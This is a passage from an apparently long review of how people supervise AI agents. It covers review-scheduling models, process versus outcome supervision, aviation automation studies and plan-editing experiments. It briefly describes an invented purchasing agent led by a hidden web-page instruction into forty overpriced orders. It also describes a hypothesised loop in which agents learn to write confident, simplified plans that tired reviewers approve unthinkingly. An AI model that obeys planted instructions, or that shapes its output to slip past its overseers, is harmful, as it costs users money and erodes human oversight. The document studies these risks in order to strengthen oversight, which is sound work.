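| After every step | 20 | 18.2% | 17.7% | 1 |
| After every five steps | 4 | 17.9% | 9.1% | 3 |
| At the end only | 1 | 16.6% | 6.6% | 11 |

If the reviewer tires, four reviews leave about half as many faulty runs as twenty, and the agent still has to redo only three steps after a caught error. A single review at the end leaves the fewest faulty runs, but it comes too late to prevent any irreversible action. The table's figures also depend on the assumption that a reviewer can judge twenty steps together as easily as one, which is often false and favours late review.

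Real inspectors' error rates are hard to estimate even in a factory. Chevalier and Wein, in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, studied a Hewlett-Packard plant that collected large amounts of data, but they could not estimate their model's inputs well enough to find the optimal policy. They settled for a simpler policy, and their limited calculations suggested that it was easily better than the factory's previous one. Someone supervising an agent at home has far less data, so a rough schedule may be the best they can do.

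### From saving states to reviewing them

Operators of large computers have to decide how often to save a long calculation in case a machine fails. The usual answer is a rule named after J. W. Young and J. T. Daly. If a save takes time C, the time between saves is W and the mean time between failures is M, then the share of time lost is roughly

C/W + W/(2M).

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost to failures, since a failure comes on average halfway between two saves and destroys W/2 of work. Saving more often raises the first term and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

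W = √(2CM).

If a save takes 4.4 seconds and the machine fails once an hour, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 4.4 × 3,600) ≈ 178 seconds, or about three minutes. Even this simple model may not fit agents, because the recovery times Akewar and Ranjan measured hardly depended on how much work a checkpoint had protected.

Human review differs in another way. A crash is obvious at once, but an agent can make a mistake and carry on until somebody checks. If the reviewer then sends it back to the last approved state, the whole interval is lost instead of half of it, and the 2 disappears from the rule. Zhao and colleagues work this out for an agent that takes n steps and gets a check after every k of them:

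T(k) = (n/k) × (k + v) / (1 − ε)ᵏ

T(k) is the expected number of steps the task takes, counting each check as v steps. A stretch of k steps contains no error with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so the agent needs 1/(1 − ε)ᵏ attempts on average to get it right. Each attempt takes k steps and one check, and the task has n/k stretches. When errors are rare and v is small, the best k is close to √(v/ε).

Suppose a check takes as long as one and a half steps in the 20-step model. The approximation gives √(1.5/0.02) ≈ 8.7 steps between checks, and the exact optimum is 7.9. The whole task would take as long as 51 steps with a check after every step, 29 with a check after every five, 28 with a check after every ten, and 32 with a single check at the end. A broad range of schedules is therefore almost equally good, and in this example checking too often wastes much more time than checking too rarely. The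 formula assumes that the checker never makes a mistake.

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with chains of 16 arithmetic steps in which the model got about 5 percent of steps wrong. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. Of the spacings they tried, those that took the least total work were 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, as they had predicted. A program did the checking, so the test shows that the formula works when checks are perfect and each takes a fixed amount of work. They also found that the error rate varied sharply between points in a chain, contrary to the assumption that every step is equally risky.

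A person takes longer to check ten steps than two. Zhao and colleagues note that if the time a check takes grows in proportion to the number of steps, the best choice is to check after every step. Waiting then saves no reading time and puts more work at risk. A real review probably also takes some fixed time, because the reviewer has to stop what they are doing and recall the task, however much there is to read. Only this fixed time is a reason to wait, so an interface that helps reviewers recall the task faster would justify more frequent checks.

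### How many actions to leave unreviewed

So far, every uncaught error has counted the same, but an agent that scrolls past the best fare does less damage than one that pays twice. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, weigh the cost of review against the harm it prevents. Their model gives the expected cost per action as

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

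Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm of an unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread from one unreviewed action to others. The first term is the cost of the reviews. The second is the harm from unreviewed actions, which grows faster than a because errors spread.

Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the spread with an invented purchasing agent that may place small orders on its own. The agent reads a supplier's web page with a hidden instruction to treat a rival's offers as unavailable. It then places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page once would have placed one bad order.

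To find the cheapest a, set the slope of T to zero:

−c + h + 2βha = 0, so a = (c − h)/(2βh).

This is a minimum because the slope increases with a whenever β is positive. If h = 0.3c and β = 1.5, then

a = 0.7c/0.9c ≈ 0.78,

and people should review about 22 percent of the actions. At h = 0.8c, a falls to 0.08, so they should review almost everything. Once h reaches c, they should review every action. If errors don't spread at all (β = 0), the answer is all or nothing, as on Lindsay and Bishop's production line: review everything if h is greater than c, and otherwise review nothing.

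In the first case, the optimum is to review about a fifth of the actions, which costs 0.73c per action. This is only slightly less than the 0.75c for reviewing nothing, while reviewing everything costs c. The result also depends heavily on β. If β were below about 1.17 instead of 1.5, reviewing nothing would cost least. Even a small change in h matters. The book describes the harm in this case as a third of the review cost, but a value of exactly one third would give a = 0.67. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated these quantities, and present the model as showing the shape of the trade-off.

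The model also assumes that a review removes all the harm. If the reviewer catches only half of it and errors don't spread, review is worthwhile only when h is more than twice c. If the reviewer tired, a would fall and each review would have less benefit.

A single value of a also doesn't determine which actions to review. If a person reviewed a random 22 percent of the actions in the Lisbon booking, most would be scrolls and clicks. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore recommend setting a separate level of autonomy for each class of action, and fixing it at zero where the law requires human review. Magentic-UI's guard already works much like this.

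### When to ask for confirmation during a run

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model built specifically for people supervising agents and tested with users. The researchers first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as filling a shopping cart and booking travel. Most compared the final screen with what they had expected and, if it looked wrong, read through the run from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers call these stages confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

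The model measures each stage in seconds of the user's time. Suppose the user has approved everything up to step i and the next confirmation comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T[i, j] = confirm(j) + P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × V[j] + Σₘ P(first error is at m) × (diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V[m − 1]).

V[x] is the shortest expected time still needed once the user has approved everything up to step x. The formula adds up the time for the confirmation, for the case with no error, and for each possible position m of the first error. After an error at m, the user has approved only the steps before it, so the remaining time is V[m − 1]. A computer works backwards from the end of the task and, for each i, chooses the j with the smallest T.

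For example, suppose two steps remain, each with an 85 percent chance of being right, and confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Confirming once after both steps takes an expected 2.4 units, while confirming after each step takes 3.1. These figures leave out the time for corrections, which is the same for both schedules. The result can reverse if steps are less reliable or take longer to redo.

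The best schedule has fewer confirmations when the agent is more reliable. In simulations of a 16-step task, it had a confirmation after nearly every step when each step was right 70 percent of the time or less. The number dropped quickly above 80 percent, and at 99 percent only the final confirmation remained. When reliability varied between steps, the best schedule had more confirmations among the less reliable ones.

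Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent in three tasks: online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every task twice, once with confirmations scheduled by the model and once with a single confirmation at the end. The researchers drew the errors from real agents' failures and placed them early, in the middle or late in the run. They set the agent's reliability between 87.5 and 93 percent per step, so only about a third of such runs would be free of errors. More reliable agents would need fewer confirmations.

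People took 264.7 seconds on average to complete a task with a single confirmation at the end, and 228.9 seconds with the model's schedule, a saving of 13.5 percent. Most of the saving came from redoing less work, since people spent 78 percent of their time waiting for the agent to work. They confirmed more often with the schedule, but each confirmation took 38 percent less time because they had fewer steps to consider.

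Intermediate confirmation cut the time by about 29 percent when the error came early and by about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late. It helped most with early errors because, as in the 20-step model, an early error that nobody notices leaves the agent with more work to redo.

The paired runs in this comparison all contained an error, so the saving applies only to faulty runs. In a run without errors, an intermediate confirmation can only add time. The study also didn't test having people confirm every step, so it doesn't show how the schedule would compare with that.

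Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate confirmations and 7 preferred a single one at the end. 83 percent agreed that the confirmations helped prevent harmful errors, but the study did not measure harm or how often participants caught errors. It is good evidence that well-placed checks save time on faulty runs and that people like them, but it is still unknown whether people catch more errors with them.

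The model can't be used to answer that either, because it assumes that people always recognise an error when they reach it. In the researchers' first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they noticed that the result was wrong but could not find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) includes a small model in which a machine asks whether its user wants A or B, and each answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The machine may ask for confirmation before acting, and if the answers disagree, it starts again. The delay from each question reduces the value of the result by 1 percent. If getting the right result immediately is worth 1, acting on the first answer is worth 0.891, asking for one confirmation is worth 0.964, and asking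 for two is worth 0.958, so the best policy is to ask for one. This assumes that the user's mistakes are independent. A user who clicks "yes" out of habit would repeat the first mistake, so the second question would not catch it.

### Learning from finished runs

A developer with thousands of completed bookings, each marked as a success or a failure, might want to know which step of the agent's routine causes trouble. The developer is trying to infer each step's quality from the final results, whereas a traveller reviewing one booking as it happens can read the step itself.

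Emadi proves that less can be learned from these final results about a step the earlier it occurs. For example, suppose an agent is either on course or off course and has a 10 percent chance of switching at every step. If it starts on course, it has a 90 percent chance of being on course after one step. After ten steps, the chance is about 55 percent, compared with 45 percent for an agent that started off course. Mistakes and corrections along the way have switched many agents in both groups, so the two groups end with nearly the same mix of successes and failures.

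In Emadi's general result, the difference that remains visible in the outcome is at most

η^(H − t) × Δ².

H is the number of steps, t is the step in question, and Δ² measures how different a good and a bad version of that step look immediately afterwards. The factor η is the largest share of this difference that can survive each later step. In the example above it is 0.64. The number of runs needed to tell good from bad grows exponentially with the distance to the end, which leads to a "critical horizon":

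H_crit ≈ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η).

Steps further from the end than this horizon are too hard to judge from n outcomes. With a million runs and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9, but only 32 if it is 0.7. Doubling the number of runs at η = 0.9 extends the horizon by fewer than seven steps, so more data helps little.

An intermediate check shortens the distance between a step and the result used to judge it, because the developer can judge earlier steps by that check instead of the final outcome. The hardest step to judge is then the one at the start of the longest unchecked stretch. If every step blurs the information equally, evenly spaced checks are best because they make the longest stretch as short as possible. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checks, the worst-case error was 40 to 47 percent lower with evenly spaced checks than with checks placed early, late or at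 random. If some steps blur the information more than others, it is best to place each check as far after the last one as the available data allows, which puts more checks where the blurring is greatest.

Emadi's argument for evenly spaced checks doesn't apply to the traveller, because she isn't trying to learn equally well about every step. Her most important check comes just before the payment, wherever that falls in the run.

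The same learning problem arises when researchers train language models to reason. They can reward a model for a right final answer (outcome supervision) or have somebody label each step as right or wrong (process supervision). Uesato and colleagues compared the two on math problems in 2022, and in 2023 Lightman and colleagues reported that step labels substantially improved mathematical reasoning. Such labels are expensive, and researchers have since developed ways to produce them automatically.

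Later theory suggests that the advantage of step labels depends on the training data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie showed in 2025 that training on step labels and training on final outcomes need broadly comparable amounts of data, provided that the examples cover well enough the situations the model will meet. Emadi argues that long chains in which any step can fail don't meet this condition. As evidence, he notes that networks trained on final outcomes to estimate a solution's chance of success gave nearly constant estimates for early steps. Running many attempts from the same starting point doesn't help much either. In Emadi's test on school mathematics, the attempts were so similar that, however many were run, they gave only about as much information as two independent ones.

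Step labels can also reward solutions that are wrong overall. If a model has a 99 percent chance of getting each of 100 steps right, it will average 99 right steps, but only 37 percent of its solutions will have no wrong steps. Emadi examined 50 solutions that a language model wrote to school mathematics problems and found that 16 percent scored at least 0.8 for their steps but had the wrong answer.

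## Studies of pilots, planners and other supervisors of automation

Researchers in aviation, medicine and software design studied what raises or lowers a reviewer's hit rate long before language-model agents existed. Most observed trained professionals using machines built for a single job, such as planning a flight route. The results depended heavily on whether the person or the machine made the first proposal.

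### Who proposes and who decides

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-level scale of ways to divide work between a person and a computer. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the best-known version in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000).

| Level | Who proposes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person | The person |
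| 2 to 4 | The machine, with all the options (2), a few (3) or one (4) | The person |
| 5 | The machine | The person, whose approval it needs before acting |
| 6 | The machine | The machine, unless the person vetoes the action in time |
| 7 to 9 | The machine | The machine, which reports afterwards always (7), on request (8) or when it chooses (9) |
| 10 | The machine | The machine, which ignores the person |

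They also divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A designer can pick a different level for each stage. The traveller's agent might search for flights without asking her but need her approval to pay.

The scale doesn't distinguish how much each approval covers. An agent that needs approval for its whole plan and one that needs approval for every click are both at level 5, although the traveller sees very different things. The scale also has no level for a machine that comments on a person's proposal. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study the operators of complex systems, accept that models of this kind may describe real operators poorly. The levels are more useful for describing automation than for predicting how well people will do.

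### When to act, ask or do nothing

A designer still has to choose a level of automation, and the best level may change from moment to moment. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed a rule for choosing while the program runs. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

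Let p be the probability that the user has the goal in question. The expected values of the three options are:

act: p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, ¬G)

ask: p × u(D, G) + (1 − p) × u(D, ¬G)

do nothing: p × u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A, ¬G)

Here u is the value of an outcome, A stands for acting, D for a dialogue with the user, G for a user who has the goal and ¬G for one who doesn't. The program picks the option with the highest expected value.

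In this example, which uses invented values, acting is worth 1 if the user wants the appointment and 0 if they don't. Asking is worth 0.9 if they want it and 0.8 if they don't, because a needless question is a small nuisance. Doing nothing is worth 0.2 if they want it and 1 if they don't. The program should then do nothing when p, the probability that the user wants the appointment, is below 22 percent, ask when it is between 22 and 89 percent, and act when it is higher. If an unwanted action did ten times as much damage (a value of −9 instead of 0), the program would have to be 99 percent sure before acting without asking.

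These thresholds assume that the user reads the question. Suppose that half the time, a user who doesn't want the appointment clicks "yes" out of habit. In the original example, asking such a user is worth only 0.4, and asking is the best option only when p is between 46 and 80 percent. Above 80 percent, it is better for the program to act without asking, because the question prevents too few unwanted appointments to justify the interruption.

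Horvitz listed twelve principles, several of which concern wrong guesses. Users should be able to start or stop the service easily and refine its results, and the program should do less when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing the day. Horvitz also timed how long several users read a message before opening the calendar, and found that LookOut should wait longer before offering help with longer messages. He did not compare LookOut's users with people who scheduled meetings by hand, so the principles are untested design advice.

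In LookOut, the uncertainty was about what the user wanted. But an agent can also make a mistake when the user's goal is clear, such as typing the wrong birth date when booking a ticket. Horvitz's rule can cover this case if p is the probability that the action is right, but somebody has to estimate that probability. LookOut learned to estimate what its user wanted from about 1,000 messages sorted into two groups, which is feasible for one narrow task but much harder for an agent that may do almost anything.

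### Pilots who started from a computer's route

A proposal can also change how the person thinks about the problem. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this with 30 airline pilots, who had flown 9,300 hours on average as commercial pilots. Each pilot had to decide what to do about bad weather on four flights. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program:

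- In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer worked out fuel, arrival time and recommended altitudes.
- In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the pilot had all these tools, but the computer also showed a route of its own at the start.

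On the first flight, from Portland to the Chicago area, all 30 pilots went north of a line of thunderstorms. Only two of the ten sketchers chose the computer's route, which passed close to the storm, and six stayed farther away. In each of the other two groups, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route. Layton and colleagues attribute this to how the sketchers worked. At one navigation point the sketchers had to choose the next leg, so they zoomed in and saw that the shorter leg ran close to the forecast storm. Several then wondered aloud what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished route on a national map and thought it looked fine.

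Both routes were reasonable, so the sketchers' extra caution made no practical difference on that flight. On the second flight, sketching was a disadvantage. Four of the ten sketchers went south of the storm, where headwinds increased fuel use by about 3 percent and flight time by eight minutes. Three of the sketchers had never opened the wind display. All ten pilots in the automatic group and nine of the ten in the on-request group took the better northern route.

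The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, tested what happens when the computer is wrong. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have merged. One sketcher, three pilots in the on-request group and four in the automatic group chose that route. Layton and colleagues regard this as evidence that an automatic proposal can lead people to choose a poor plan, but the groups were small. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least as large as that between one in ten and four in ten would arise about 30 percent of the time if the version made no difference. The first flight gives stronger evidence that a proposal changes what people choose, but the proposal on that flight did no harm.

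The pilots who accepted the poor route were still thinking about the problem. The table shows how many pilots in each group worked out routes in more than one direction, such as both north and south of a storm.

| Flight | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Chicago area | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
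| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On the third flight, the automatic group compared more alternatives than the others. Several of its members worked out a western route, rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence along its last third, and went back to the computer's route without examining it as strictly. They treated the computer's route as the default and would replace it only with a route that had no faults. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route after all.

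Building the route by hand did not guarantee a good one either. The sketcher who chose the eastern route picked the best next point each time and never compared whole routes. Another sketcher flew all the way around the storm and used 24 percent more fuel than the sensible western route required. Working step by step made pilots look closely at each leg, but some of them neglected the route as a whole.

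Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should show the best route in each direction and leave the choice to the pilot, who would have to look at the data to decide. They did not test this, and they warn that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and overlook a better one. An agent could similarly show the traveller a cheap flight and an early one, with the reasons for each.

### Why consent to each action breaks down

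Layton's pilots had time to compare plans, but Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied pilots who had to approve or block a machine's actions (level 5 on the scale) while flying. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have noticed before consenting.

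The conflicts were of two kinds, defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong or impossible, for example a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is sound, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the instruction in an unexpected way.

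Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the displays and to pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a case where automation does more than the pilot asked. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude limits stored for the descent, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to keep to those limits. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they mostly check whether the change they asked for has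 happened. Similarly, if the traveller approves a change to a later flight and the airline's form also removes her suitcase from the booking, she will probably check the departure time and not notice that the suitcase has been removed.

Pilots may miss an error even when they look in the right place. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

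Saving the pilot work could also make errors harder to catch. In a 1999 simulator study, one version of the cockpit loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. According to Olson, pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they reacted late or tried to fix an autopilot that was working correctly. Entering the assigned altitude by hand gives pilots a chance to compare it with their current altitude, which they lose when they only press "accept".

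Distrust didn't make pilots better at checking. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation contributed to missed conflicts. A reviewer who distrusts an agent may still not know which detail to check. Olson and Sarter's publications examine nearly the same factors and probably draw on the same simulator sessions, so they are best treated as one body of evidence.

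The 2001 experiment shows that trained people can give consent without understanding what they have approved. It had no comparison group working without consent, so it can't show that another arrangement would have done better. The main alternative is management by exception, in which the machine acts on its own and the person steps in only when necessary. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this arrangement with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, and describe it as a dilemma. A controller who steps in early may interrupt something that would have resolved itself, but waiting for clear evidence may leave too little time to act.

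### Machines that check the person's steps

Another way to keep the person engaged is to have the person do the work and the machine look for mistakes. A critiquing system takes the problem and the user's partial or finished solution and returns criticism. Researchers at DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence laboratory, recommend such systems for open-ended work where giving a program complete knowledge is impractical, and for users who don't want to hand over their decisions.

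Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critiquing system on medical technologists, who check patients' blood for antibodies that could make a transfusion dangerous. A technologist typically works through a list of possible antibodies and rules them out one at a time, so a wrong step can remove the correct answer long before the final diagnosis. One group solved four cases with the system and another solved them without decision support. The group with the system had a lower misdiagnosis rate, and the probability that chance alone would produce such a difference was below 0.000005. Guerlain and colleagues published a fuller account in 1999.

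This is some of the best evidence that checking steps can improve results, because the researchers measured correct diagnoses and not just confidence or satisfaction. But a program was checking a person, and a program doesn't get tired over many steps as a human supervisor may. The comparison group had no decision support, so the result doesn't show whether a critic works better than a program that proposes its own diagnosis.

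From 2004, NASA staff used a tool called MAPGEN to plan the daily activities of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. The software could build a plan from the scientists' requests, and staff could add, remove or move activities. If they moved one activity, the software shifted others where necessary to keep the plan within its rules about order and timing. It could do this because engineers had written the rules in a form that a program could check. This solves a common problem with editing single steps, which is that a sensible change in one place can break something elsewhere. Specialists used MAPGEN daily for years, which shows that they found it workable, but no matching team planned the same days without it, so nobody knows how many errors it prevented.

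### Whether supervision wears down the supervisor

All these experiments lasted hours. A person who supervises a machine for years may also lose the ability to do the work, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator then gets little practice and knows less about what is happening at any moment. But failures tend to occur in unusual situations, which demand more skill than ordinary operation.

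This argument has influenced design rules. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a standard from the US aviation regulator, warns that less active involvement may slow an operator's response in an emergency and weaken their skills. Olson describes a 1994 crash at Nagoya that shows how hard it can be to take over. During the landing, the copilot accidentally switched the autopilot to a mode for abandoning the landing. The crew kept trying to descend while the autopilot was set to climb, and they never worked out why the aircraft was resisting them. It stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Being able to move the controls was of little use to the crew because they didn't understand what the autopilot was doing.

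Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who only approve agents' work gradually lose the expertise and attention they need to approve it well. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to read. The agents may then learn to write confident, simplified plans that are easier to approve without thinking.

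Mitchell and colleagues cite several kinds of studies, none of which tests their whole claim. One found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Brain activity during writing is weak evidence about whether the same people would find fewer errors in an agent's work. Another study found that experienced developers assumed an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions are risky, but the developers may have made them from the start, so they aren't evidence of decline. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on skill loss under other kinds of automation, and developers' accounts of how dull it is to supervise agents.

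The claim that supervising agents wears people down is plausible, but it rests mostly on analogy. To show it, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months. They could plant errors in the agents' work at the beginning and the end, and compare the change in the share of errors caught with that of a group who kept doing the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues report no such experiment.

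Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both tired attention and fading skill:

- Deliberate friction makes the reviewer think before approving. For example, the interface could ask them to record their own decision before it shows the agent's, or to name the assumption on which their approval depends.
- Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with an agent and without one. Shifts and enforced breaks limit how long anyone has to concentrate.
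- Training includes regular practice without AI, and lessons in recognising typical errors and noticing when one's own attention is fading.

In Layton's experiment, drawing a route point by point was slower than accepting one, and it made pilots on the first flight think about the uncertain forecast. On the second flight, the same extra work left several of them with a worse route. Such friction seems to help when it directs attention to the detail that matters, but a designer can't always know in advance which detail that is. Mitchell and colleagues add that users may dislike systems that keep them from relying too heavily on AI.

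They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. The aviation studies partly support this, since pilots with thousands of hours of experience still missed what their automation was doing.

A more practical objection is that people shouldn't do routine checks at all. A program can compare the birth date on a form with the date in the traveller's profile every time, without the lapses that boredom causes in people. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree, and one of their remedies is to automate any check that doesn't require judgement. Some developers go further and have a second model review an agent's actions. But if programs handle the routine cases, Bainbridge's irony applies again, because the reviewer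 sees only the rare and difficult ones, with less practice and less knowledge of how the agent usually behaves.

Automation can sometimes help supervisors more than it hinders them. Olson summarises studies in which pilots had to detect failures while an autopilot flew the approach to landing. Automation could improve their performance when it reduced their workload without removing the feedback they needed. For an agent filling in a traveller's form, this suggests automating the date comparison but still showing her the completed form, so that she can notice problems the automated checks don't cover.

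### What should carry over to language-model agents

The problems caused by limited attention should carry over to people supervising AI agents, since they affected professionals who knew their work well. There is no reason to expect a traveller who books one flight a year to be better than an airline pilot at resisting a ready-made proposal or noticing an unrequested change. Agents may make such changes harder to notice. A flight computer follows fixed rules, so a pilot can in principle learn that a new runway deletes the altitude limits. A language model may handle the same request differently each time, which makes it harder for users to form the expectations that Olson and Sarter's pilots lacked.

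The successes are less certain to carry over to AI agents, because AIDA and MAPGEN worked in domains where experts had already written down what counts as a mistake. Some parts of an agent's work are like this, such as checking that two calendar entries don't overlap or that a payment matches the agreed price. But no complete set of rules exists for a request like "find me a pleasant hotel near the conference", so the reviewer has to use their own judgement.

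Bainbridge's argument also applies differently to supervisors who never learned to do the work themselves. Pilots and experienced programmers can preserve their skills by practising without automation. Someone who has always written software through an agent may never have acquired those skills, so rotating them back to manual work would mean training them from scratch. Similarly, the traveller may never have known that some countries require six months' validity on a passport, though she can already check a date of birth and will not forget how.

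The benefit of working through a plan one step at a time may depend most on expertise. The sketching group in Layton's study looked closely at a leg that ran near a storm, and they knew that storms can move in ways the forecast doesn't predict. A traveller who opens the fare conditions at a comparable step in her booking will see the restriction on changes, but she may not know that her conference often moves its opening day.

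## Experiments in which people edit an agent's plan or steps

Reviewers who can edit an agent's plan can do more than accept or reject it, but they can also damage a correct plan. Since 2024, researchers have tested this kind of editing with language-model agents on everyday errands, data analysis, literature research and programming. In three of the four main experiments, participants felt more in control or found the agent easier to steer. None of the four showed a significant overall improvement in the finished work.

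### Editing the plan, controlling the actions, or both

He and colleagues split 248 participants, recruited online, into four groups. One group could edit the agent's plan before it ran, one could approve, correct or replace each action during the run, one could do both, and one could do neither. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result. Everyone worked on the same six tasks and started from the same six plans, three of which were faulty. The table shows how often each group ended with the right result, ignoring harmless extra actions.

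| Task | Agent's plan | Neither power | Action control only | Plan editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two currency trades | Faulty | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card payment | Faulty | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3. TV repair booking | Faulty | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Alarm setting | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5. Return flight | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
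| 6. Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The four averages do not differ significantly, but losses on some tasks nearly cancelled gains on others. People with both powers did better than people with neither on tasks 1, 3 and 6 (by 13, 8 and 16 percentage points) and worse on tasks 2, 4 and 5 (by 3, 13 and 8 points). A different mix of tasks could have put them clearly ahead or behind, so the results for individual tasks are more informative than the averages.

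In Task 1, the agent's plan had a fault that people could fix by editing it. The task was to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan had two main steps, logging in and trading, and the trading step contained both trades. The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so it bought the euros, never sold the dollars, and failed every time. Controlling the actions didn't help, because a person could correct the purchase but had no step left in which to order the sale. Splitting the trading step in two in the plan editor would have solved the problem. The tutorial had explained the one-action rule, yet only 10 to 13 percent of the people with the editor got the right result. Most people apparently saw nothing to fix, since 89 and 80 percent of those in the two groups without the editor said they trusted the plan.

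In task 4, the user wants an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning except Thursday, when it should ring at 8 p.m. The agent correctly planned to set the weekday alarm, cancel it for Thursday and set the evening one. The success rate was 95 percent when nobody intervened and 75 percent when people had only the plan editor.

A participant could easily cause such a failure by deleting the cancellation because it looked superfluous, which would leave the Thursday morning alarm in place. Deleting a step took one click and removed all the details under it, and some participants said they wanted an undo function. Across all tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times, more often than they added or split them. The worsened plans account for nearly all of the drop in task 4. When He and colleagues left them out, success with the editor alone was 94 percent. The experiment may understate the damage slightly,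 because the researchers excluded four participants who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

Editing significantly lowered the quality of all three correct plans. The TV repair plan in task 3 was already faulty before editing, and its average rating also fell, from 3.0 to 2.7 in one group and 2.9 in the other. The plan ended with a step for notifying the user, but the agent had no action for this and booked the repair a second time. Deleting that step would have fixed the plan.

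In Task 6, the plan was correct but the agent carried it out badly. The user wants a week in Japan with a list of sights and a visit to the deer park in Nara on 4 October. The agent was supposed to draft several routes and let the user choose one. Instead, it chose the first route itself, when the second was the right one, and then used the wrong route for the hotel booking. The plan editor did not help, because the error was not in the plan. Control over the agent's actions raised the share of people who ended up with the right trip from 6 to 23 percent, so most people with that control still did not get the right trip. This was the only task in which control over the actions made a significant difference to whether the result was correct.

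Neither power improved calibrated trust. In all four groups, people's trust in the plan matched its quality about half the time, about as often as blind trust would. Being able to edit also made the work more mentally demanding, hurried and frustrating, and it lowered people's confidence in the plan. He and colleagues had expected working on a plan to make people more critical of its faults. The extra effort seems to have made them less sure of themselves without helping them tell a good plan from a bad one.

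### What a stronger agent would change

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Even when it had a high-quality plan, it produced a wrong result in 235 of 717 cases. In almost half of these failures, it could not produce a valid action, and in nearly all the others it got a detail wrong, such as the route number. Current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, so the gain from action control in task 6 is a poor guide to how much it would help today.

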